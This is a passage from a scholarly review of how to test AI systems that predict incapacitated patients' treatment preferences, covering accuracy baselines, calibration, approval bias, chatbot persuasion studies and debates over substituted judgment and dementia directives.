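A larger test used machine learning but no language model. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want CPR. They trained three models, one on demographic facts, one on information that hospital records usually contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. They tested the models on people whose answers they had not used for training. The best result was 70.6%, and all three models predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did.

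Most people in the same survey wanted CPR, so a program that predicted "yes" for everyone would be right about 63% to 65% of the time, only five to seven points below the best model. The share who wanted CPR was 63.3% among the 667 people in *I Wish I Knew* and 65.2% in the larger sample that Meier and colleagues analyzed. The samples overlap but are not identical, so this baseline is approximate.

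A high match rate can be misleading, as another question from the survey shows. The question was whether people would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures if they lost capacity and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. Partners predicted the answer correctly 81.3% of the time, but 94.6% of people said yes, so predicting yes for everyone would have been more accurate.

On that question, 8.4% of partners were wrong and about 10% had no idea. If a study counts "no idea" as a mistake, a model that always guesses has an advantage over a partner who admits not knowing.

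The overall match rate also doesn't show who receives the wrong predictions. Suppose 65 of 100 patients want CPR, and two systems are each right about 71 of the patients:

| | Right about the 65 who want CPR | Right about the 35 who refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 62 (95%) | 9 (26%) |
| System B | 49 (75%) | 22 (63%) |

System A would lead doctors to attempt CPR on 26 people who had refused it, and system B would lead them to attempt it on 13. But B makes more mistakes about people who want CPR, so overall accuracy can hide this difference. Researchers should report accuracy separately for people who gave the common answer and people who gave the uncommon one.

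### Tests with simulated patients

*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on 50 invented patients who lacked capacity and each faced an urgent treatment decision. The researchers wrote five profiles of each patient's values in different formats, including numerical rankings and short narratives, and had language models recommend what to do. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Scores were highest when the values came as a short narrative. Because the patients were invented, the researchers had only the experts' opinions of how well a recommendation fit a written profile, which can't show how often a real patient would have chosen it.

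In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) counted how often GPT-4's predictions matched the choices of synthetic patients. They used a *discrete choice experiment*, a survey that asks people to choose repeatedly between options described by the same few attributes. The options were cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. The researchers used answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, who each answered 48 questions. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

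GPT-4 predicted choices correctly 70.5% of the time when every patient had the same sample questions and 69.9% when the questions were chosen at random. In another experiment, accuracy was barely better than chance with 5 sample answers (53%), rose to 64% with 10, and then leveled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more noticeably. If real patients are similar, this method would need more than a handful of choices, but a very long questionnaire would add little.

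The 95% confidence interval for the first result was narrow, from 68.3% to 72.7%, but it applies only to synthetic patients of the same kind. GPT-4's accuracy with real patients may be quite different. An earlier conference report by the same researchers, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, compared GPT-4's 70% with a typical caregiver accuracy of 50%. The later article describes GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, which fits the 68% surrogate average much better.

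The synthetic patients also had similar preferences, as the team notes in a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (May 2026). GPT-4 could therefore have done well by learning what all of them wanted. The follow-up used 605 synthetic patients with more varied preferences, each of whom made six choices between donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in the waiting time, how long they would work normally and how long they would work poorly. GPT-4 predicted one choice from some of the others:

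| Earlier choices in the prompt | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

GPT-4 was right three times in four after seeing only one of a person's choices, which contains very little information about how they weigh three attributes. Most of its accuracy probably came from knowing which kidneys nearly everyone would prefer. Testing it with no earlier choices would show how accurate it is from that knowledge alone.

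Randomness in the synthetic choices also limits how accurate any system can be. The kidney data came from a version of the logistic formula, so when one option's utility is 1 higher than the other's, even a system that knew the simulated patient's exact weights would be wrong 27% of the time. An 80% match rate could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it, depending on how far apart the options' utilities were.

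Other evidence suggests that language models make poor use of such answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict more. The examples improved the predictions little or not at all with any consistency. A small neural network fitted to the same person's answers was right about 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the answers evidently contained enough information to personalize the predictions, but the language models didn't use it. Newer models may do better, but for now this result is a reason to use an explicit value model, as GUIDE does.

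### Calibration

A match rate is an average over many predictions, but a family has to decide how much to trust one. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities are correct on average, so that about 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of wanting CPR do want it. The *Brier score* measures the quality of such probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

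Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that patient $i$ wants CPR, and $o_i$ is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose again that 65 of 100 patients want CPR, and that a questionnaire divides them into two groups of 50. In one group, 45 want CPR, and in the other, 20 do. Three systems might report the following:

| System | Stated chance of wanting CPR | Match rate | Brier score |
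|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the questionnaire | 65% for everyone | 65% | 0.228 |
| Uses it with suitable confidence | 90% or 40%, depending on the group | 75% | 0.165 |
| Uses it with too much confidence | 95% or 5%, depending on the group | 75% | 0.228 |

The last system makes the same yes-or-no predictions as the one above it, but it is so overconfident that its Brier score is no better than if it told every family that 65% of patients want CPR. The first system is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one patient from another, so calibration isn't enough by itself either.

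In the study of donor kidneys, GPT-4 also rated its confidence in each prediction. Its confidence averaged 75.6 out of 100 with one earlier choice and about 79 with three or five, close to its accuracy each time. This is encouraging, but a system that reported 79 every time would match its accuracy just as well. A hospital would need to know whether predictions made with 60% confidence are wrong more often than those made with 95%. Cheng and colleagues list calibration among the areas that need more work.

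### How consistently people repeat their own answers

People sometimes answer the same question differently at different times, so a 100% match rate is not a realistic target. The best evidence on how much this inconsistency matters comes from outside medicine. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later.

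According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the study's well-known 85% figure is accuracy as a percentage of people's own consistency, and the share of answers predicted correctly was lower. Earp and colleagues cite the figure as an accuracy of about 85%, approaching people's own consistency.

Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the raw match rates. Dividing these by people's own consistency puts them on the same scale as the famous 85%:

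| Source of the prediction | Match rate | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

On the adjusted scale, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so a score of 85% is only 10 points better. In the raw figures, personal information still helped substantially. With the interview and survey answers, Claude's accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from that of the majority answer to the rate at which people's own answers stayed the same.

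How consistently people repeat their own answers is a useful benchmark for predictions, but not a strict upper limit. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time, their answers on two occasions will agree only about 79% of the time, because either answer can be the unusual one. A system that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88% of the time.

Medical preferences may be less stable over longer periods. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. The 30% is a share of patients rather than answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 79.5%. Still, it means a system could match what a patient said last year but not what she would say now. A test of medical predictions should therefore ask people the same questions twice, as Park and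 colleagues did.

Their study also checked whether predictions fitted the individual or just a typical person. When Claude had only demographic facts, its predictions matched those it made for a person it knew nothing about 75% of the time, and matched the real person's answers 61% of the time. When it had the interview and survey answers, it matched the real person more often (73%) than it matched its predictions for the unknown person (64%). The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2. But the gap between people who attended religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 points to 3.9, which is a concern for a medical system because religion often affects choices about life support.

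A patient may not need to do the full two-hour interview. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Personal information did not help Claude predict what people did with real money. Participants played five games that involved decisions such as how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they respond to incentives. A system that predicts a patient's questionnaire answers well may be less accurate when the patient's choice has real consequences.

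### Which tests reached an unforeseen situation

The tests differ in how close they came to a decision unlike any the person had discussed:

| Test | What the system used | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | Facts about the person, and other people's answers about CPR | The person's answer about CPR |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | Up to 28 choices between treatments | More choices with the same four attributes |
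| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | One to five choices between kidneys | Another choice with the same three attributes |
| Nolan and colleagues | A written profile of values | No patient's choice; experts rated the advice |
| Park and colleagues | An interview and survey answers | Different survey questions, and choices in games |
| P4-DT | Ratings, decisions in scenarios and free text | The patient's treatment choices |

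Neither the CPR study nor the two choice experiments tested an unforeseen situation. The CPR question was about what people would want in their current state of health, which may reveal little about what they would want after a severe stroke. The choice experiments varied only the amounts of the same attributes, so no new consideration could arise. Nolan and colleagues applied general values to specific decisions, but had no real patient's choice to compare with the result.

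Park and colleagues came closest to testing predictions about unforeseen situations. They removed survey questions that duplicated something in the interview, and withheld the answer to each question that Claude had to predict. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. The remaining half are more like unforeseen situations, but the questions were about social attitudes, not treatment. The games differed more from the interviews, and personal information didn't help predict people's choices in them.

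P4-DT's 81.7% result would be evidence about unforeseen situations only if the test scenarios differed in kind from the ones it learned from. Changing the illness isn't enough if the patient still faces the same trade-off between longer life and comfort. A clearer test would withhold a whole type of decision from the system. For example, researchers could ask patients about ventilators, dialysis and CPR, have the system predict whether they would accept painful rehabilitation that would restore their independence, and then ask the patients.

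## Why a person's approval is weak evidence of a match

Asking people whether a system represents them is much easier than testing it on new kinds of decisions, but people sometimes approve answers that differ from their own. ACPAgent's participants did this nine times, approving the opposite of what they had chosen themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied how this can happen by having people help build their own agents, then separately checking how well the agents matched them.

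### Agents for household energy

Twelve British adults helped build agents to represent them on household energy, a subject on which few people have firm opinions. Each participant first answered a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5 turned the answers into a written profile, which the participant corrected and extended in an interview of about an hour. Many corrections toned down praise. One man whose profile called him environmentally responsible said that "whether I really am is another matter". Other corrections added facts the survey had missed, such as a health condition that would make a colder house a problem.

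Participants then tested the agent on a few scenarios, answering each one themselves before reading the agent's answer. In one scenario, a supplier offered households a third off their bill if they accepted a power limit on winter evenings that was too low to run a cooker. If the two answers clearly differed, GPT-5 revised the profile using the participant's comments, and the agent tried the same scenario again.

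The last stage was a survey with five new scenarios, which participants and agents answered separately. In it, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. None had seen their agent's answers to the new scenarios.

Those answers matched the participants' only some of the time. Agreement ranged from an agent that always took the same side as its participant to one that almost never did. Most disagreements were moderate but systematic. Some participants chose "neither support nor oppose", which no agent did, and agents expressed strong support or opposition more often than participants did.

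The agents also resembled one another more than the participants did. In one scenario, a school offered its neighbors cheap solar power and asked them to give up part of the discount to pay for summer activities. The participants chose widely different discounts, while the agents' choices clustered around the middle of the scale.

Some of the worst results came from a plan to slow the charging of all electric cars when wind and solar power were scarce. Participants who opposed the plan worried that they might need the car urgently. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no such details and wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid or appealed to general principles such as their "core values". Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan.

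Agents did best on questions where most participants agreed with one another. On those questions, an agent could give the right answer without using the profile.

These results come from 12 people and one language model, so they can't show how common such mismatches are. People also answer unfamiliar questions inconsistently, so even a perfect agent would have disagreed with some of them. But random inconsistency doesn't explain why the agents never chose the neutral option, or why they always leaned the same way on car charging.

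### Why people approved

One likely reason is that testing tended to stop once the answers looked right. Suppose one agent answers 60% of new questions correctly and another answers 90%. The weaker agent has a 22% chance of getting three test questions right at the first attempt, and the stronger one has a 73% chance, so three correct first attempts are useful evidence. But if a developer revises the profile after every mistake and repeats the question until the answer fits, both agents finish with three correct answers. Only the first attempts help show which agent is better, and a participant may not keep count of them.

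General descriptions can also feel personal. In a 1949 study by the psychologist Bertram Forer, people rated generic personality statements as highly accurate when they believed the statements were tailored to them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that people find favorable descriptions more accurate and consider their source more skilled. Fell's profiles were mostly favorable. They also contained real details about the participant's home and family, which may have made the vaguer parts more convincing.

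Pride may have contributed too, since people tend to overvalue things they helped to make. Some users interviewed for *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) considered an AI system more trustworthy after customizing it, although its performance may not have improved. But Fell had no comparison group that rated agents made without their help, so the study can't show that taking part increased trust. Personalization alone doesn't always increase trust. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people felt that an AI system influenced them more when it used their personal context, but using that context had no detectable effect on their trust in the system.

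Finally, people may approve an opinion they would like to hold rather than the one they do hold. One of Fell's participants supported varying the price of discounted energy for poorer households by time of day, partly because this might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it would be for some households to change their routines. The participant then said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

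### Corrections that fit only the test case

A correction can fix one answer without improving the agent's understanding of the person. Fell's agents strongly favored a social tariff, a discount on energy for households receiving certain benefits. One participant opposed it, but their agent kept supporting it until the profile specifically included their preference for other ways of helping people with bills. In the later survey, a new scenario offered households on benefits a lower price cap if they let their supplier control when their heating ran. The agent opposed this, citing the preference for other kinds of help, but the participant was neutral.

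The same could happen with the invented patient. Suppose an agent predicts that she would refuse painful rehabilitation for her hip, and she replies that she would accept it. If the developer adds "She would accept rehabilitation for her hip" to her profile, the agent will get that question right. But the profile still doesn't include her reason, which is that she dreads depending on others, so the agent may wrongly predict that she would refuse a painful operation that would let her dress herself. The developer should record her reason and then test the agent on a different decision where it applies.

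### Three ways to reach agreement

Fell points out that a person and an agent can come to agree because the agent moves toward the person, the person moves toward the agent, or both move. In all three cases, the person can answer yes when asked afterwards whether the agent represents them.

There is a good case for letting people revise their answers after reading the agent's. One of Fell's participants, a man aged 65 to 74, had opposed automated control of his appliances. After reading the agent's answer, he realized that he objected only to control by other people, and said he would rather manage his energy use himself "with smart controls". The agent's answer helped him distinguish automated control from control by other people, just as the question about rehabilitation separates pain from dependence. A test that compared the agent's answer only with his first answer would count the agent's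 as an error, even though his second answer was probably a better statement of his view.

Persuading a person with good reasons may clarify her values. Many patients stop wanting CPR when they learn how rarely it works, and few people would call that manipulation. A patient might also change her answer because an agent reminds her of something she cares about but had overlooked.

A conversation that helps someone understand themselves can also shape what they conclude. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives the example of a user telling Claude about a difficult day at work. The user already interprets the day by choosing which details to include. If Claude replies that it was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation, the user may adopt an interpretation that would not otherwise have occurred to them.

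People may also overlook changes to their recorded choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected reply labeled as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the reply they had rejected.

The replies were about unfamiliar subjects, but similar tricks have worked with political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered the survey answers of Swedish voters, who detected no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried this in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't notice the change, and their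 voting intentions did not shift, so people who miss a swap may still have a view of their own. These experiments suggest that people don't always check a statement of their view against what they actually thought, though an honest agent wouldn't pass off its answer as the patient's.

People can approve of how an AI agent represents them even when their own answers change. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. An agent interviewed each person and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and said nothing they wouldn't have said. Yet their own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points from start to end. No group filled in the budget twice without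 going through the process, so part of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. Even so, we can't tell from participants' approval whether they were comparing the agent with their original view or their new one.

### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, people aren't told which answer is meant to be theirs. A developer could show a patient two unlabeled predictions with reasons, one from her own agent and one from a similar patient's agent, and ask which represents her better. If patients picked their own agent's answer only about half the time, their approval would reflect how plausible the answers sounded in general. Fell did not run such a test.

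In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with outside readers. British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, and an AI model wrote a version of each from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

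On average, the AI versions made writers seem more extreme, more confident and more like one another to readers who didn't know which version they had received. Fell's agents were similarly more decisive and uniform than the people they represented. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning a new group about this did not change how often they preferred the AI version. The readers' impressions don't show which paragraph was closer to what a writer thought, since some people hold stronger opinions than they manage to put on paper. But they do show that writers approved versions with changes many of them would have objected to.

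### Delayed retests

Asking again later can show whether a change lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Others read a fixed AI-written text about it. Right after the conversations, those who had talked with a chatbot put more weight on personal interests, especially success and status, than those who had read the text. The difference was almost gone by the next task in the same session.

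A change that fades this quickly looks more like a passing influence than a discovery about oneself. The conversations also took longer than reading the text, which may explain part of the effect. People's ratings of the language models did not predict whose values had shifted, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as a check on influence.

A lasting change isn't necessarily clarification, however. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness about acts they had rated below 5:

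| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral argument.

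A retest also needs a comparison group, because patients' preferences for end-of-life care change over time even without an agent, according to *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. In the medical trial reported in *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status*, doctors used a checklist to discuss resuscitation with hospital patients. Several years later, these patients were still more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded preference against resuscitation. But both groups had forgotten much of what they once knew about resuscitation and its chances of success, so patients can evidently keep a preference after forgetting the facts behind it.

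### An agent arguing the other side

The most informative test is to assign people at random to agents that argue for opposite conclusions. Suppose that half of patients in the invented patient's position would accept rehabilitation without talking to any agent. The test might come out in either of these ways:

| Result | Accept after an agent argues for rehabilitation | Accept after an agent argues against it |
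|---|---|---|
| Both groups move the same way | 70% | 70% |
| Each group moves toward its agent | 70% | 30% |

In the first case, the side the agent took made no difference. Patients may have learned something useful from both agents, such as how much independence they would regain. In the second case, a patient's answer depended on which agent she happened to get, so her approval of that agent is very weak evidence of what she valued beforehand.

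*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 124 people. Each person discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued for following moral rules, and the other for doing whatever produces the best overall consequences. Each group moved toward its model's principle, and most of the shift remained two weeks later.

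Neither group became significantly less attached to the other principle, so each model may have only drawn attention to something people already cared about. Even then, which principle gained weight depended on chance, and in a medical decision that could determine which treatment the patient chooses.

The first result in the table isn't conclusive either, because both agents could share a bias. In Rahman and colleagues' study, language models from three companies moved people's values in nearly the same direction, even though the models had been instructed not to promote any values.

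A hospital can adapt parts of these tests, although it can't compare a patient with a version of herself who met a different agent. It can record her answer before showing her the prediction, as *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) did with 88 online workers. If she then wants to change her answer, an interviewer can give her the best case for each option and ask again some days later, without the agent. Her reasons are worth recording each time, although in interviews for *Same, same, but different?*, older people sometimes kept a choice while changing their reasons, or changed a choice without being able to explain why. If the patient can't explain the change, the system should keep both answers and not treat the later one as a correction.

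## Whether a predicted choice is what the person would want

A match rate measures how often predictions agree with what people said while they were well enough to answer questions. But a family asking what an unconscious relative would want may mean any of five things: what she once said, what she would say if she could speak today, what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts, what she would stand by after thinking it over, or what she seems to want now. For many patients, all five lead to the same treatment, but they conflicted for a Dutch woman whose case reached the country's Supreme Court.

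### Mrs. Cornel

*On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) discusses a patient under the name Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When she received the same diagnosis in 2012, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband. Dutch doctors may perform euthanasia under strict conditions. In 2015, while her family doctor still considered her competent, she signed a new version that asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

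Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her will. She no longer recognized herself in the mirror. Most mornings she was calm, but her usual mood was anxious, angry or despairing, and at night she searched the corridors for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when her doctor, Marinou Arends, offered to help her die, she said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes. After consulting two independent physicians and the family, who all agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably, Arends sedated her without telling her and carried out the euthanasia. A district court acquitted Arends of all charges, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020.

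| Possible target | What it gives for Mrs. Cornel |
|---|---|
| What she said | Euthanasia once she could not live at home (2012), or when she judged the time right (2015) |
| What she would say today, if she had capacity for an hour | Perhaps the same, though she might find the calm mornings worth having |
| What she would choose if well informed | Probably little different, since she had watched her mother's illness closely |
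| What she would endorse after reflection | Depends on whether she would regard the trauma of her mother's illness as a good reason or as a fear to overcome |
| What she seemed to want when ill | Her husband, and often to die, but not with Arends's help |

A system trained on the 2012 directive could have predicted what it said perfectly without helping anyone choose between these rows. Wijsbek and Nys side with the court. They think it made no sense to ask Mrs. Cornel to confirm her request, because she no longer understood what euthanasia was. They also admit that they sympathize with people who find it reprehensible to kill someone who doesn't know it is about to happen.

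### A question that may lack an answer

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate should make the decision the patient would make now if she were competent (the second row). *What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, 2007) argues that this instruction is incomplete because it doesn't specify how competent the surrogate should imagine her to be. Broström's doctoral thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), builds on this argument and adds that the instruction also leaves open her beliefs, her mood and the circumstances in which she decides. A surrogate could imagine her as she was when last competent, at her most competent, acting in character, or deciding under ideal conditions, and each could lead to a different decision.

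Suppose the invented patient with the broken hip minds dependence far more than pain when she is rested, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Her chance of accepting rehabilitation, which adds 5 points of pain and removes 5 points of dependence, is then 88%. After a night of severe pain, the weights are 0.3 for dependence and 0.6 for pain, and the chance is 18%. Averaging the two chances gives 53%, which is close to the earlier 50% prediction. One more question could have settled that earlier prediction, but here her weights in both states are already known, and someone still has to choose which state counts.

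The most direct reply is that the gap often does no harm. If a patient would refuse to be kept alive for years in a permanent coma whether she was rested or tired, frightened or calm, it doesn't matter which of these states her surrogate imagines her in. Developers could check for this by predicting her choice under several descriptions of her state and reporting any disagreement instead of averaging the predictions.

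A more ambitious reply, from Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), is that surrogates should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. They call this the *endorsed life* approach. What she valued is a fact about her past, so nobody has to imagine an unconscious patient making a decision. Asking what she would choose is still a useful rule of thumb, because people usually choose in line with their values.

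Phillips and Wendler accept that this approach still leaves some cases open, because a person's values often fit several options equally well. They see no point in guessing which pair of socks an unconscious patient would have picked. That is convincing for socks but harder to accept when her values fit both continuing and stopping life support, although neither decision would then go against what she valued. A match-rate test would still count one of the decisions as an error.

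### Correcting the patient's choices

Some choices rest on mistakes, as when people want resuscitation because they overestimate how often it works. A system that perfectly predicted people's stated choices would reproduce these mistakes. Philosophers use the term *idealized preferences* for what a person would want with better information or more careful thought. Broström argues that surrogates should imagine a patient who knows the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and isn't unduly influenced by others.

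Phillips and Wendler defend a similar correction. They argue that if an unconscious man often misjudged probabilities, misjudging them again on his behalf shows him no respect. They also extend the example of the patient who avoids needles, arguing that if she refused injections because her religion forbade them, the surrogate should refuse them too. But if she refused out of a fear that she was ashamed of, considered baseless and could never overcome, they argue that her past refusals are no reason to withhold antibiotics now.

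These two patients differ in how they regarded their own refusals. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the problem that behavior alone can't show whether a choice reflects what someone wants or a mistake. A patient's regret helps with this problem because it is evidence that she herself counts the choice as a mistake. An interviewer could collect such evidence by asking which past medical decisions she wishes she had made differently. Few of the questionnaires behind today's value models seem to include this question.

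One objection is that people have a right to choose badly. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, points out that respect for autonomy means letting people smoke even when they would prefer to quit. If only corrected choices deserved respect, others would be free to take away their cigarettes. Phillips and Wendler reply that this right protects people's control over their own lives. An unconscious patient who left no instructions has no such control, and copying her probable mistakes would not restore it.

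A more serious worry is where the corrections should stop. A doctor who thinks a Jehovah's Witness is wrong about God might conclude that a well-informed version of the patient would accept a blood transfusion. A language model could do the same without anyone noticing, since its own default priorities already influence its predictions. The safest rule is probably to correct only mistakes about what the patient would have accepted as facts, such as survival rates, and impulses she disowned. Where her record contains no sign of regret, the system should leave her choices as they are.

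Even facts are a problem when they include what an illness feels like, because a person might have to experience dementia to understand it fully, and the experience could change her priorities. Wijsbek and Nys answer that people can learn a good deal by watching and talking to others who have the illness, as Mrs. Cornel had done for twelve years. They compare this to deciding whether to have children by observing parents.

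### Whether preferences are the right target

Phillips and Wendler treat choices as evidence of something more basic. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject the common assumption in alignment research that preferences represent human values adequately and that AI systems should therefore satisfy them. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of the values behind them, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to the systems' social roles, and they argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms.

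The objection about a common scale applies to the weights in the invented patient's value model. Suppose she can't decide between two more years of life and being at home with her family at the end. The logistic formula would treat her as indifferent and predict that a few extra months of life would lead her to choose the longer life. But if she can't compare the two goods, the extra months may not help her decide. Unlike a system limited to numerical weights, a written profile can record whether she is indifferent or unable to compare them.

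The best reply is that the norm for surrogates, substituted judgment, itself depends on the patient's preferences. Norms also can't determine which of two patients with broken hips would want rehabilitation. But they are needed to decide which of the five targets a system should aim at, because no amount of data about a patient's choices settles that.

### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

The legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagree about cases where what a patient once said conflicts with what she seems to want now. Dworkin considers two reasons for respecting people's choices. The first is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, earlier instructions about dementia would count for little, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced. He prefers the second reason, that autonomy lets people shape their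 lives as a whole according to their own values. Someone who dreads years of dementia may feel that they would spoil the character of her entire life, and on this view her earlier decision should stand unless she changed her mind while still competent.

Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, doctors should give him the blood, because he has made a new decision. But if an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled by the transfusion once he recovered, Dworkin argues that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, even though he is pleading for it. Dworkin accepts that, by the same reasoning, if a patient with dementia has a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment, her right to autonomy requires doctors to refuse her later pleas for it. He allows that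 they might have other reasons, such as humanity, for treating her anyway.

The standard test case is Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. *Advance Directives* (Carter 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He concludes that doctors should follow it and that doing so would be for her own good, because her earlier judgment about what makes her life a success matters more than her present enjoyment.

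*Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, Dresser thinks decision makers should assess the patient's current interests. Privacy or dignity, for example, may no longer affect the well-being of someone with severe mental impairment. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) adds that people often misjudge what life with dementia would be like, and that patients may have forgotten the values behind their instructions.

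The argument from misjudgment works best against directives based on a fear of suffering, but some people object to dementia itself, however pleasant it might be. Wijsbek and Nys quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for whom the prospect of happily watching the *Teletubbies* would be the "culmination" of dementia's horror. They also distinguish dementia from physical disability. Unlike a person who starts using a wheelchair, someone with severe dementia can't reconsider what matters to her, so she has lost sight of her old values without rejecting them.

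The weakest point in Dworkin's position is the assumption that such patients no longer have values of their own. Carter describes a reply by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease still consider some things important, think they are right to do so, and tie their self-worth to them. Carter also doubts that a good life needs a consistent story, since people sensibly drop old ambitions. At 18, Carter was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music, but later gave up the idea without regret. Carter concludes that doctors should overrule Margo's directive when a painless treatment would save her life.

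For a system that predicts choices, the most important part of Dworkin's argument is that a claim based on past autonomy requires an actual decision about the circumstances the patient is now in. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit her former habits and way of life. If Margo had left no directive, Dworkin would treat a prediction that she would have refused treatment only as evidence about her best interests. That evidence could still matter, since he includes the character of her whole life among those interests. For Dresser, the prediction would mainly describe priorities that Margo no longer has.

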